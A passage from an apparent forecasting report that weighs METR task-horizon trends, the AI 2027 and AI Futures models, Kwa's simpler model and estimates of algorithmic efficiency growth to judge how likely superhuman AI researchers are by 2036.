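| 7 months | 3.3x | March 2030 | January 2034 |
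| 14 months | 1.8x | June 2033 | March 2041 |

The first doubling time is slightly shorter than the recent trend, the second matches the original 2019–2025 trend, and the third is twice as long as the second. Only the slowest growth combined with the larger target fails to reach the target by 2036. Agents would miss the 100-work-year target only if the doubling time averaged more than about ten months from now on, and the one-work-year target only if it averaged more than 21 months.

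An error in the starting horizon has a limited effect. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter, reaching either target takes 1.2 more doublings, which adds about four months at the fastest pace, eight at the middle one and seventeen at the slowest. The doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling needed to reach the target. Raising it from 7 to 14 months delays the larger target by more than seven years.

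### From a date to a probability

The formula gives one date for each set of inputs but doesn't show how likely those inputs are. Neither does a confidence interval for the past trend, because it describes growth that has already happened. To get a probability, a forecaster has to add distributions for the future doubling time and the target, and a probability that the trend will last.

An illustrative forecast might use a lognormal distribution for the future doubling time, with a median of 7 months and an 80% range of 3.5 to 14 months. This distribution is cautious compared with recent growth. It implies a 98% chance that the horizon reaches one work-year by the end of 2036, and a 74% chance that it reaches 100 work-years. A forecaster who thinks the milestone needs 10,000 work-years, the size of a very large research programme, would give it a 44% chance.

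If the three targets seem equally plausible, the average probability is 72%. It falls to 50% if the trend has only a 70% chance of lasting and the milestone would not be reached by 2036 without it. To get below 10%, a forecaster would have to give the trend less than a 14% chance of lasting, or choose a much longer doubling time or a much larger target.

The chance that the trend lasts is also the input that METR's data constrain least. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the results from the larger suite. The models fit the past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

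METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the task horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. But a logistic curve looks exponential early on, so the absence of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about the 2030s.

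The forecaster therefore needs reasons from outside the trend. Growth could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research, or slow down if training compute grows more slowly. A break could also be temporary. A two-year pause would delay every date in the table by two years, and five of the six would still fall before the end of 2036.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Even a horizon of 100 work-years on METR's tasks would not by itself make an AI transformative. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, unstated knowledge and results that no program can score. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

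METR's human times are also for people who are new to the project. An eight-hour task would take a new employee or a freelancer about eight hours, but someone who knew the code well might finish it much sooner. A horizon of one work-year therefore corresponds to less than a year of an experienced employee's work.

Data from inside AI companies give a first indication of how large the gap is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably around two to four hours, at most about a tenth of the working week assumed above.

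Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates that the frontier horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure. This implies that agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

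Naam estimated these models' METR-style horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, so errors in that conversion carry over into his ratios. The 80% horizons also have a known weakness. METR's curve has only two parameters, so METR (2026) cannot fit its upper and lower parts separately, and doing better on very hard tasks can even lower an agent's 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If they are too long, part of Naam's gap comes from the fitted curve rather than the messiness of real work.

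OpenAI's figures suggest another explanation for part of the gap. Its 50% horizon of around three hours is 15 times its 80% horizon of 12 minutes, compared with a factor of 5 in the illustrative METR curve. Success therefore depends less on task length at OpenAI than in the METR curve, and the kind of work seems to matter a great deal. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, but a 75% failure rate for complex coding on the systems that run trained models.

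If the gap stays constant, it delays the dates by a fixed number of doublings. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years at seven months each. This moves the date for 100 work-years from January 2034 to the end of 2036.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR-style trend. This is the more serious objection, since it concerns the doubling time. Starting from 12 minutes, the 80% horizon would need to double at least every nine months to reach one work-year by the end of 2036, and every six months to reach 100 work-years. Four months of data from one company cannot establish the long-run rate. Employees may also give agents a different mix of tasks from month to month, and they are likely to hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the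 progress.

### High reliability

Some work needs far more than 50% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

On the illustrative curve with a β of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 12 minutes, which is 7.7 doublings shorter. With a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach one work-year in August 2034 and 100 work-years in July 2038. Requiring 99% reliability on 100-work-year projects is therefore enough to push the original METR trend past 2036, although with a doubling time of 3.6 months the date would still be in late 2032.

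The 12-minute figure depends on the shape of the curve far from where most of the data lie. If an agent instead had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, three times as long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that repeated runs of the same task can reveal how the risk of failure changes during the task, whereas success curves cannot. Measuring this would help show whether long projects fail because small errors accumulate or because the agent cannot do particular steps.

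The reliability a milestone requires depends partly on how easily someone can check the result. If a test reliably detects bad work, a company can run several agents and keep whatever passes. This works best when failures are random. In METR's data, an agent tends to fail the same task every time, so another run will often not help.

The next table shows how many months various shortfalls would add to any date calculated from the 50% horizon.

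| Shortfall in the horizon | Extra doublings | At 3.6 months | At 7 months | At 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x (systematic error in human times) | 1.2 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 33x (Naam's comparison for OpenAI) | 5.0 | 18 | 35 | 71 |
| 200x (99% success on the illustrative curve) | 7.7 | 28 | 54 | 107 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some problems twice. For example, Naam's figure already includes part of the unreliability on messy work.

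### Other domains and work that is hard to check

METR also found similar exponential trends outside its software suite, but with horizons at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A domain that lags 1,000-fold behind software but grows equally fast would reach any given horizon ten doublings later, which is three years at the recent pace and almost six at the original one.

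These other trends are weaker evidence than the software trend. A critic writing in Transformer points out that many of the task times are guesses, that the tasks have similar problems with realism, and that AI companies train their models heavily on all these kinds of benchmark. The trends could therefore agree because they share errors.

A time horizon may tell forecasters little in domains where task length doesn't predict AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans took was a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a ten-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a one-hour task, the length at which success crosses 50% is poorly defined, and extrapolating its growth cannot give a useful date. AI may still be progressing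 quickly in such domains, but forecasters need another way to measure that progress.

AI may also improve more slowly at work whose success is hard to check. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it is good. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress in April 2026 were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

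Two tasks in METR's November update test judgement more directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks depend more than coding does on the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs.

These results lower confidence that long software horizons will lead directly to the automation of all research. They measure how well models exercise judgement now but not how fast that judgement is improving, so they can't be used to estimate a later date. If judgement improves as fast as coding has, today's shortfall may delay full automation by only a few years. If it improves much more slowly, software horizons could reach 100 work-years in the early 2030s while research still depends on people to decide what is worth doing.

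## Models that combine the task-horizon trend with research automation

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has been building models in which faster research and slower growth in computing power can change the pace of the task-horizon trend. Kwa has built a much smaller model, partly to see how much the results depend on the details of the model.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The group's first attempt, the *Timelines Forecast*, accompanied AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It predicts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.

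The AI 2027 scenario moves faster than its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was 2028. Eli Lifland's median was 2030.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend. The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

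4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) months

Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years requires 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months at a constant pace or 37 months on the superexponential curve. The simulation then shortened both estimates by assuming that AI would speed up research during that period.

The second method predicted when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and added a guessed delay for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. With Lifland's settings, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028. According to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forum version of the document, every forecast gave 2027 a substantial chance.

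### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the equations and code. Titotal found that the superexponential curve makes the horizon infinite within four years, whatever its starting value, because the formula above never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. When someone lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

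*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the forecasters tie the pace of doubling to what AI can already do. This reading is consistent with their assumption, but it also means that the date when the curve becomes infinite depends only on the current doubling time and the 10% by which each successive doubling time shrinks. Nobody had measured that 10%, and the original simulation gave it no uncertainty.

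titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data.

When run backwards, the model implied that AI had slowed research in 2022, multiplying its speed by about 0.6. This mistake came from a bug in how the code interpolated AI's effect on research between the present, when the multiplier was 1.1, and the arrival of the superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The bug made the simulated AI speed up research far too early, and fixing it alone made the median forecast nine months later.

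Critics also objected to how the model was presented. The simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, because each forecaster entered his own date instead. A widely shared graph of the predicted horizon did not come from the model and contained a separate bug. The forecasters apologised for the graph and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

The corrections, together with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This is a serious change for a scenario set in 2027, but it matters much less for 2036, since the corrected median is still seven years earlier.

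The forecasters still defend their view of the curve's shape, and now think they should have given the superexponential more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon, which a purely exponential trend cannot reach with a finite amount of effective compute. They add that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to the next.

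The first argument shows that growth must at some point become faster than exponential if such an AI is possible, but that could happen after the Automated Coder milestone. titotal disputes the second argument because AI learns from examples, and far fewer worked examples exist of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's replacement model, released in December 2025, still uses the horizon trend, but only to set the training requirement. The modeller plots the 80% horizon against effective compute, extends the line to the horizon judged sufficient for an Automated Coder, and reads off the effective compute needed. The date then depends on how fast the simulated company reaches that level.

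The simulated company has growing supplies of computing power and staff. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding, which lets researchers run experiments faster, although the computing power available for experiments limits the gain. AI's research taste also improves, which makes each experiment more useful. This process continues until the simulation reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher.

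What happens next depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the fastest ones to reach superintelligence are among these.

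With median settings, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model's superexponential run and in December 2031 in the new model. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference of about five years to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Revised estimates, mainly of horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
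| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from fixing the model, and only a small part came from new data. The first model had no diminishing returns. It set β to zero in the equation introduced with the Full Takeoff Model, so a lasting doubling of research effort would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The authors had not realised they were assuming this.

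### What Lifland's distribution implies for 2036

With Lifland's settings, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. After his adjustments, his overall distribution gives a 10% chance before mid-2027, 50% before mid-2032 and 90% before 2085.

The end of 2036 is four and a half years after Lifland's median. If probability accumulated evenly between the median and his 90% date of 2085, the probability by the end of 2036 would be 53%. More of it should fall in the earlier years, and a lognormal curve through the same two dates gives 62%. For the probability by the end of 2036 to be below 10%, Lifland's 10% date would have to be nine and a half years later.

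Later milestones are less likely by 2036. Lifland's distribution gives at least a 51% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2033, and he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the Automated Coder. If the speed of that later progress is independent of when the Automated Coder arrives, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036 is at least 30%. In the model, earlier arrival tends to go with faster progress afterwards, which would raise this figure, though Kokotajlo doubts that this is true in reality.

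### The parameter that makes doublings easier or harder

The new model still requires an estimate of the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the one before. A value of 1 makes the horizon exponential in effective compute, and a value below 1 makes it superexponential. Lifland's median is 0.92.

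Fourteen doublings would raise an 80% horizon from half an hour to about four work-years. The table shows how long the doublings take if effective compute grows steadily and the first one takes four months.

| d | Growth in effective compute, in units of the first doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 8.6 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 14 | 4.7 years |
| 1.08 | 24.2 | 8.1 years |

The dates spread further apart in the full model because it also projects slower growth in compute after about 2030, and a high d leaves the hardest doublings for those years. According to Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), changing d can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

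One user of the public website set d to 1, which makes the trend exponential, and got 2042 for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo made the same change to his own settings and got 2034, or 2030 if he also used the recent four-month doubling time. The eight-year difference between 2042 and 2034 presumably comes from the other inputs, so an exponential trend doesn't by itself delay the Automated Coder past 2036.

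Still, simulation cannot determine the value of d. Lifland based his value partly on his own experience of how a four-month coding project differs from a one-month one, and partly on which values fitted past horizons reasonably well. A forecaster who thinks long projects get steadily harder for AI can choose a value above 1 and get a forecast in the 2040s without contradicting any measurement so far.

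### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine d. His model therefore leaves horizons out and relates effective compute directly to the automation share. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the automation share. The first equation is the one used in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, with research input split into labour and computing power. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people concentrating on whatever AI cannot yet do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and to computing power.

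In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks. The automation velocity, v, sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. Kwa draws his inputs from these ranges, which he calls educated guesses.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
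| Automation share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes f from 50% to 73% | 4.5x to 67x |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Sum of α and ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x a year, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |

The third row strongly affects how much more effective compute it takes to go from 50% to 99% automation. The increase is about 1,000 times at the fast end, about 500,000 times in the middle of the range, and about 240 million times at the slow end.

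Kwa deliberately made three conservative assumptions. The horizon trend gives software efficiency no superexponential boost, AI approaches but never reaches full automation of research, and people cannot compensate for a task that AI is unable to do by doing more of the others. One simplification makes the model less conservative, because it lets extra computing power substitute for scarce labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

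The median simulation reaches 99% automation in the second half of 2032. In most simulations, research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035, which Kwa regards as clearly transformative. The estimate is rough, since he spent about 15 hours on the work and sampled 40 trajectories. He also doubts that the model can be tested against past data, because AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

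The date depends mostly on how quickly automation proceeds and how strongly returns diminish (β). If β is 0.9 and everything else varies as usual, the median moves only to 2034. Slow automation moves the median to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than about 37 times as much effective compute. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns. Labour's share has little effect because labour and computing power both grow quickly in the model.

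In a hand calculation from the equations, f reaches 99% in early 2033 if every input is in the middle of its range. If β is 1 and automation is at its slowest, f reaches 99% only in about 2042, but it is already about 96% at the end of 2036. People would then be doing about 4% of the work they would otherwise have to do.

AI progress may already be ahead of the middle trajectory, in which AI multiplies research labour by a little over two at the end of 2026 and by ten in early 2029. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the multiplier at one company, Anthropic, is already about ten.

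### Does every reasonable model put superhuman researchers before 2036?

After experimenting with these models, Kwa concludes that any reasonable one will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". The wall he has in mind is something like a slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff around 2030, with no new architecture and no new way for laboratories to turn spending into better performance.

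Most of the models' central estimates fall before 2036. GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. With updated inputs, the Full Takeoff Model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The main exception is Davidson's original median of 2043, which was based on growth rates that have proved too low.

Reasonable settings can also give later dates. Lifland's December distribution put a 38% probability on an Automated Coder arriving after 2036. A superhuman researcher must meet a further requirement, excellent research taste. Kwa's ranges include combinations that reach 99% automation in the 2040s, and nobody has yet collected the evidence about β and v needed to call those combinations unreasonable.

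Kwa's conclusions also go beyond what his model calculates. The model treats research as one pool of tasks and has no separate term for research taste. If the last 1% of tasks consists of deciding which experiments are worth running, a company at 99% automation could be enormously productive and still depend on its best people. This dependence would affect the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher more than the probability of transformative AI, because research output would have risen several-hundredfold either way.

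A forecaster who fully accepts the claim can still put the 2036 probability below 10%, but only by giving more than 90% to its exceptions, a wall in AI progress or a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to trust a trend for about as long as it has already lasted. The horizon data begin in 2019, so the rule now supports extrapolation to around 2034. It gives no reason to expect a wall before then, and little confidence about the years after.

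### The revisions of 2026

The group's forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, new horizon measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

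In August the group added two other anchors for the training requirement. One is based on coding uplift, and its simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift reaches 20x in May 2028.

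This method is easier to interpret than the horizon because its target is much clearer, but its starting value is poorly known. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible figure. From there, the excess over 1x must double 8.9 times, which moves the date to spring 2030. With that starting value, the date would miss 2036 only if the doubling time were more than 14 months.

The other new anchor is revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model extends that trend to a revenue level that might accompany an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that the three anchors gave similar dates, but this agreement is weak evidence because the same people guessed the inputs for all three, and all three use the model's projection of effective compute.

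Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the model for the first time, found it overconfident. With his settings, it gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland and colleagues published the following overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, which all assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The figures in the last column are interpolations between the published dates.

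| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Above 90% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | At least 81% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | About 70% |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their group's AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%, and by August their range was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, its coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027.

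The measures behind the average differ widely. Naam calculates that at 80% success the horizons in the original scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own research work, and 114 times as long as Google's. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research also lagged well behind most of the other measures. Three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal in three months reflects poor measurement of AI's effect on research speed, as well as any change in the effect itself.

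### A forecast that gave four percent to what happened

The November update starts from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts, had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

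All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support the new view. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028. Most of this evidence comes from one company over about a year, so the agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

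The authors also ran the AI Futures Model using only simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these simulations is February 2027, three months after the post was published. The median is later if the simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

Filtering is a sound way to learn from an observation if the model contains the true explanation. Here the surviving runs are at the far edge of the distribution, and in the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, or if extra computing power for experiments caused much of it, as Tadepalli argues, the filter keeps the wrong runs. The authors list possible reasons for the model's failure but reach no firm conclusion about which is right.

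Others have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

The model has made large errors in both directions. The April 2025 version predicted progress that was too fast, partly because of a bug and a missing equation. If METR is right, the predictions of its successor proved too slow within a year of release. Lifland's median for automated coding moved from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to January 2030 in sixteen months, and the November revision then moved it earlier again. These forecasts normally shift by two or three years, so a date quoted to the month deserves little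 trust.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that forecasters had generally underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is some reason not to correct the model's latest error by assuming that progress will soon slow, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s, when compute may grow at a very different rate.

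A miss of this kind should also lower confidence in the model as a whole. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure that the model was broadly right, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 25% chance of seeing the acceleration METR reports. Taking the model's own figure as 4%, Bayes' rule cuts the 80% to 39%:

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.39

The other 61% goes to explanations outside the model. Some imply earlier dates, such as AI contributing to research at a lower level of capability than the model assumed, and others imply later dates, such as the acceleration being a temporary gain on benchmarks. Kokotajlo's dates and his figure of more than 90% for an Automated Coder by 2036 therefore look overconfident. But even if every outside explanation ruled out an Automated Coder by 2036, a 39% weight on a model that gives 90% would still imply a probability of 35%.

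## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth and their effect on the forecasts

In a note for METR, Kwa names two main uncertainties in forecasting when AI research will be automated: how to measure algorithmic progress and how automation depends on effective compute. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the compute that different methods need to reach the same result. Their estimates depend on which methods, results and model sizes they compare.

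### Two ways to measure efficiency

The first way is to fit a scaling law with a time term to models that developers have already trained. In simplified form, this is the Chinchilla law with two added factors:

L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year. If a and b are positive, later models reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If each year's improvements have the same effect as using 1.6x as many parameters and 1.7x as much data, algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7x a year.

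The second way is to train models with old and new methods and compare the compute they need to reach the same score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C / f(C). The gain can therefore depend on the size of the training run. For example, a new method could reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and a factor of 10 in a large one.

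In a fit to past models, the time term includes everything that changed from year to year, such as better training data. It can also include some of the benefit of size. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1x a year, so newer models are usually larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated total gain about tenfold. Controlled experiments avoid the problem, but they cover only the methods researchers chose to test, usually on small models and often with the training data held fixed.

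Both approaches usually cover only pretraining, the initial training on text, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a model work longer on each problem. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That equals about two years of progress at 3x a year, although reasoning models cost more to run.

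In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures for faster progress and found it in three. The fourth uses WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Estimates of pretraining efficiency therefore probably understate recent progress on the tasks that developers train for.

### Estimates for 2012 to 2025

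The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted time-dependent scaling laws to hundreds of past models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency grows 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). Over ten years, the low end of that range multiplies efficiency by about 340 and the high end by about 100 million.

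Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced these gains by swapping out, one at a time, the components of a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the Transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. This is less than the factor of 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual savings. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76x. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000x for the same period, 2012 to 2023.

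Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves gives an advantage of about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels. Dividing compute between parameters and data according to the Chinchilla rule contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these by the 2023 figure gives a total gain of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

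That result relies on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is for training runs of about 10^22 FLOP. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent could change the 352x estimate considerably. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain.

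*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects instead that the experiments did not test methods used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including a new optimizer and training a model to predict several tokens at once. The study by Gundlach and colleagues covers inventions up to 2023, so this objection casts more doubt on whether its rate applies today than on its account of the earlier period.

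Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested a part that those experiments left out. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because loss is not comparable across datasets, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth a 12.0x increase in compute, and better models were worth 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year.

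Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also point out that much research on model design makes larger training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison at a fixed small scale captures little of this benefit.

| Estimate | Period | Efficiency growth per year |
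|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fit to past models | 2012–2023 | 2.7x (95% interval 1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large models | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 2012–2023 | 1.5x |
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9x |

The small-model figures are probably too low for a frontier developer, and none of the four includes reinforcement learning or reasoning. A long-run rate of 2x to 3x for pretraining fits all of this evidence reasonably well.

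### What OpenAI's pretraining losses show

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is central to AI's advance and that developers should compare this progress when setting shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

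Two straight lines fitted to the loss meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast as the forecasting models assume. Under a scaling law,

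rate of fall in loss = exponent × gap to the floor × growth rate of effective compute

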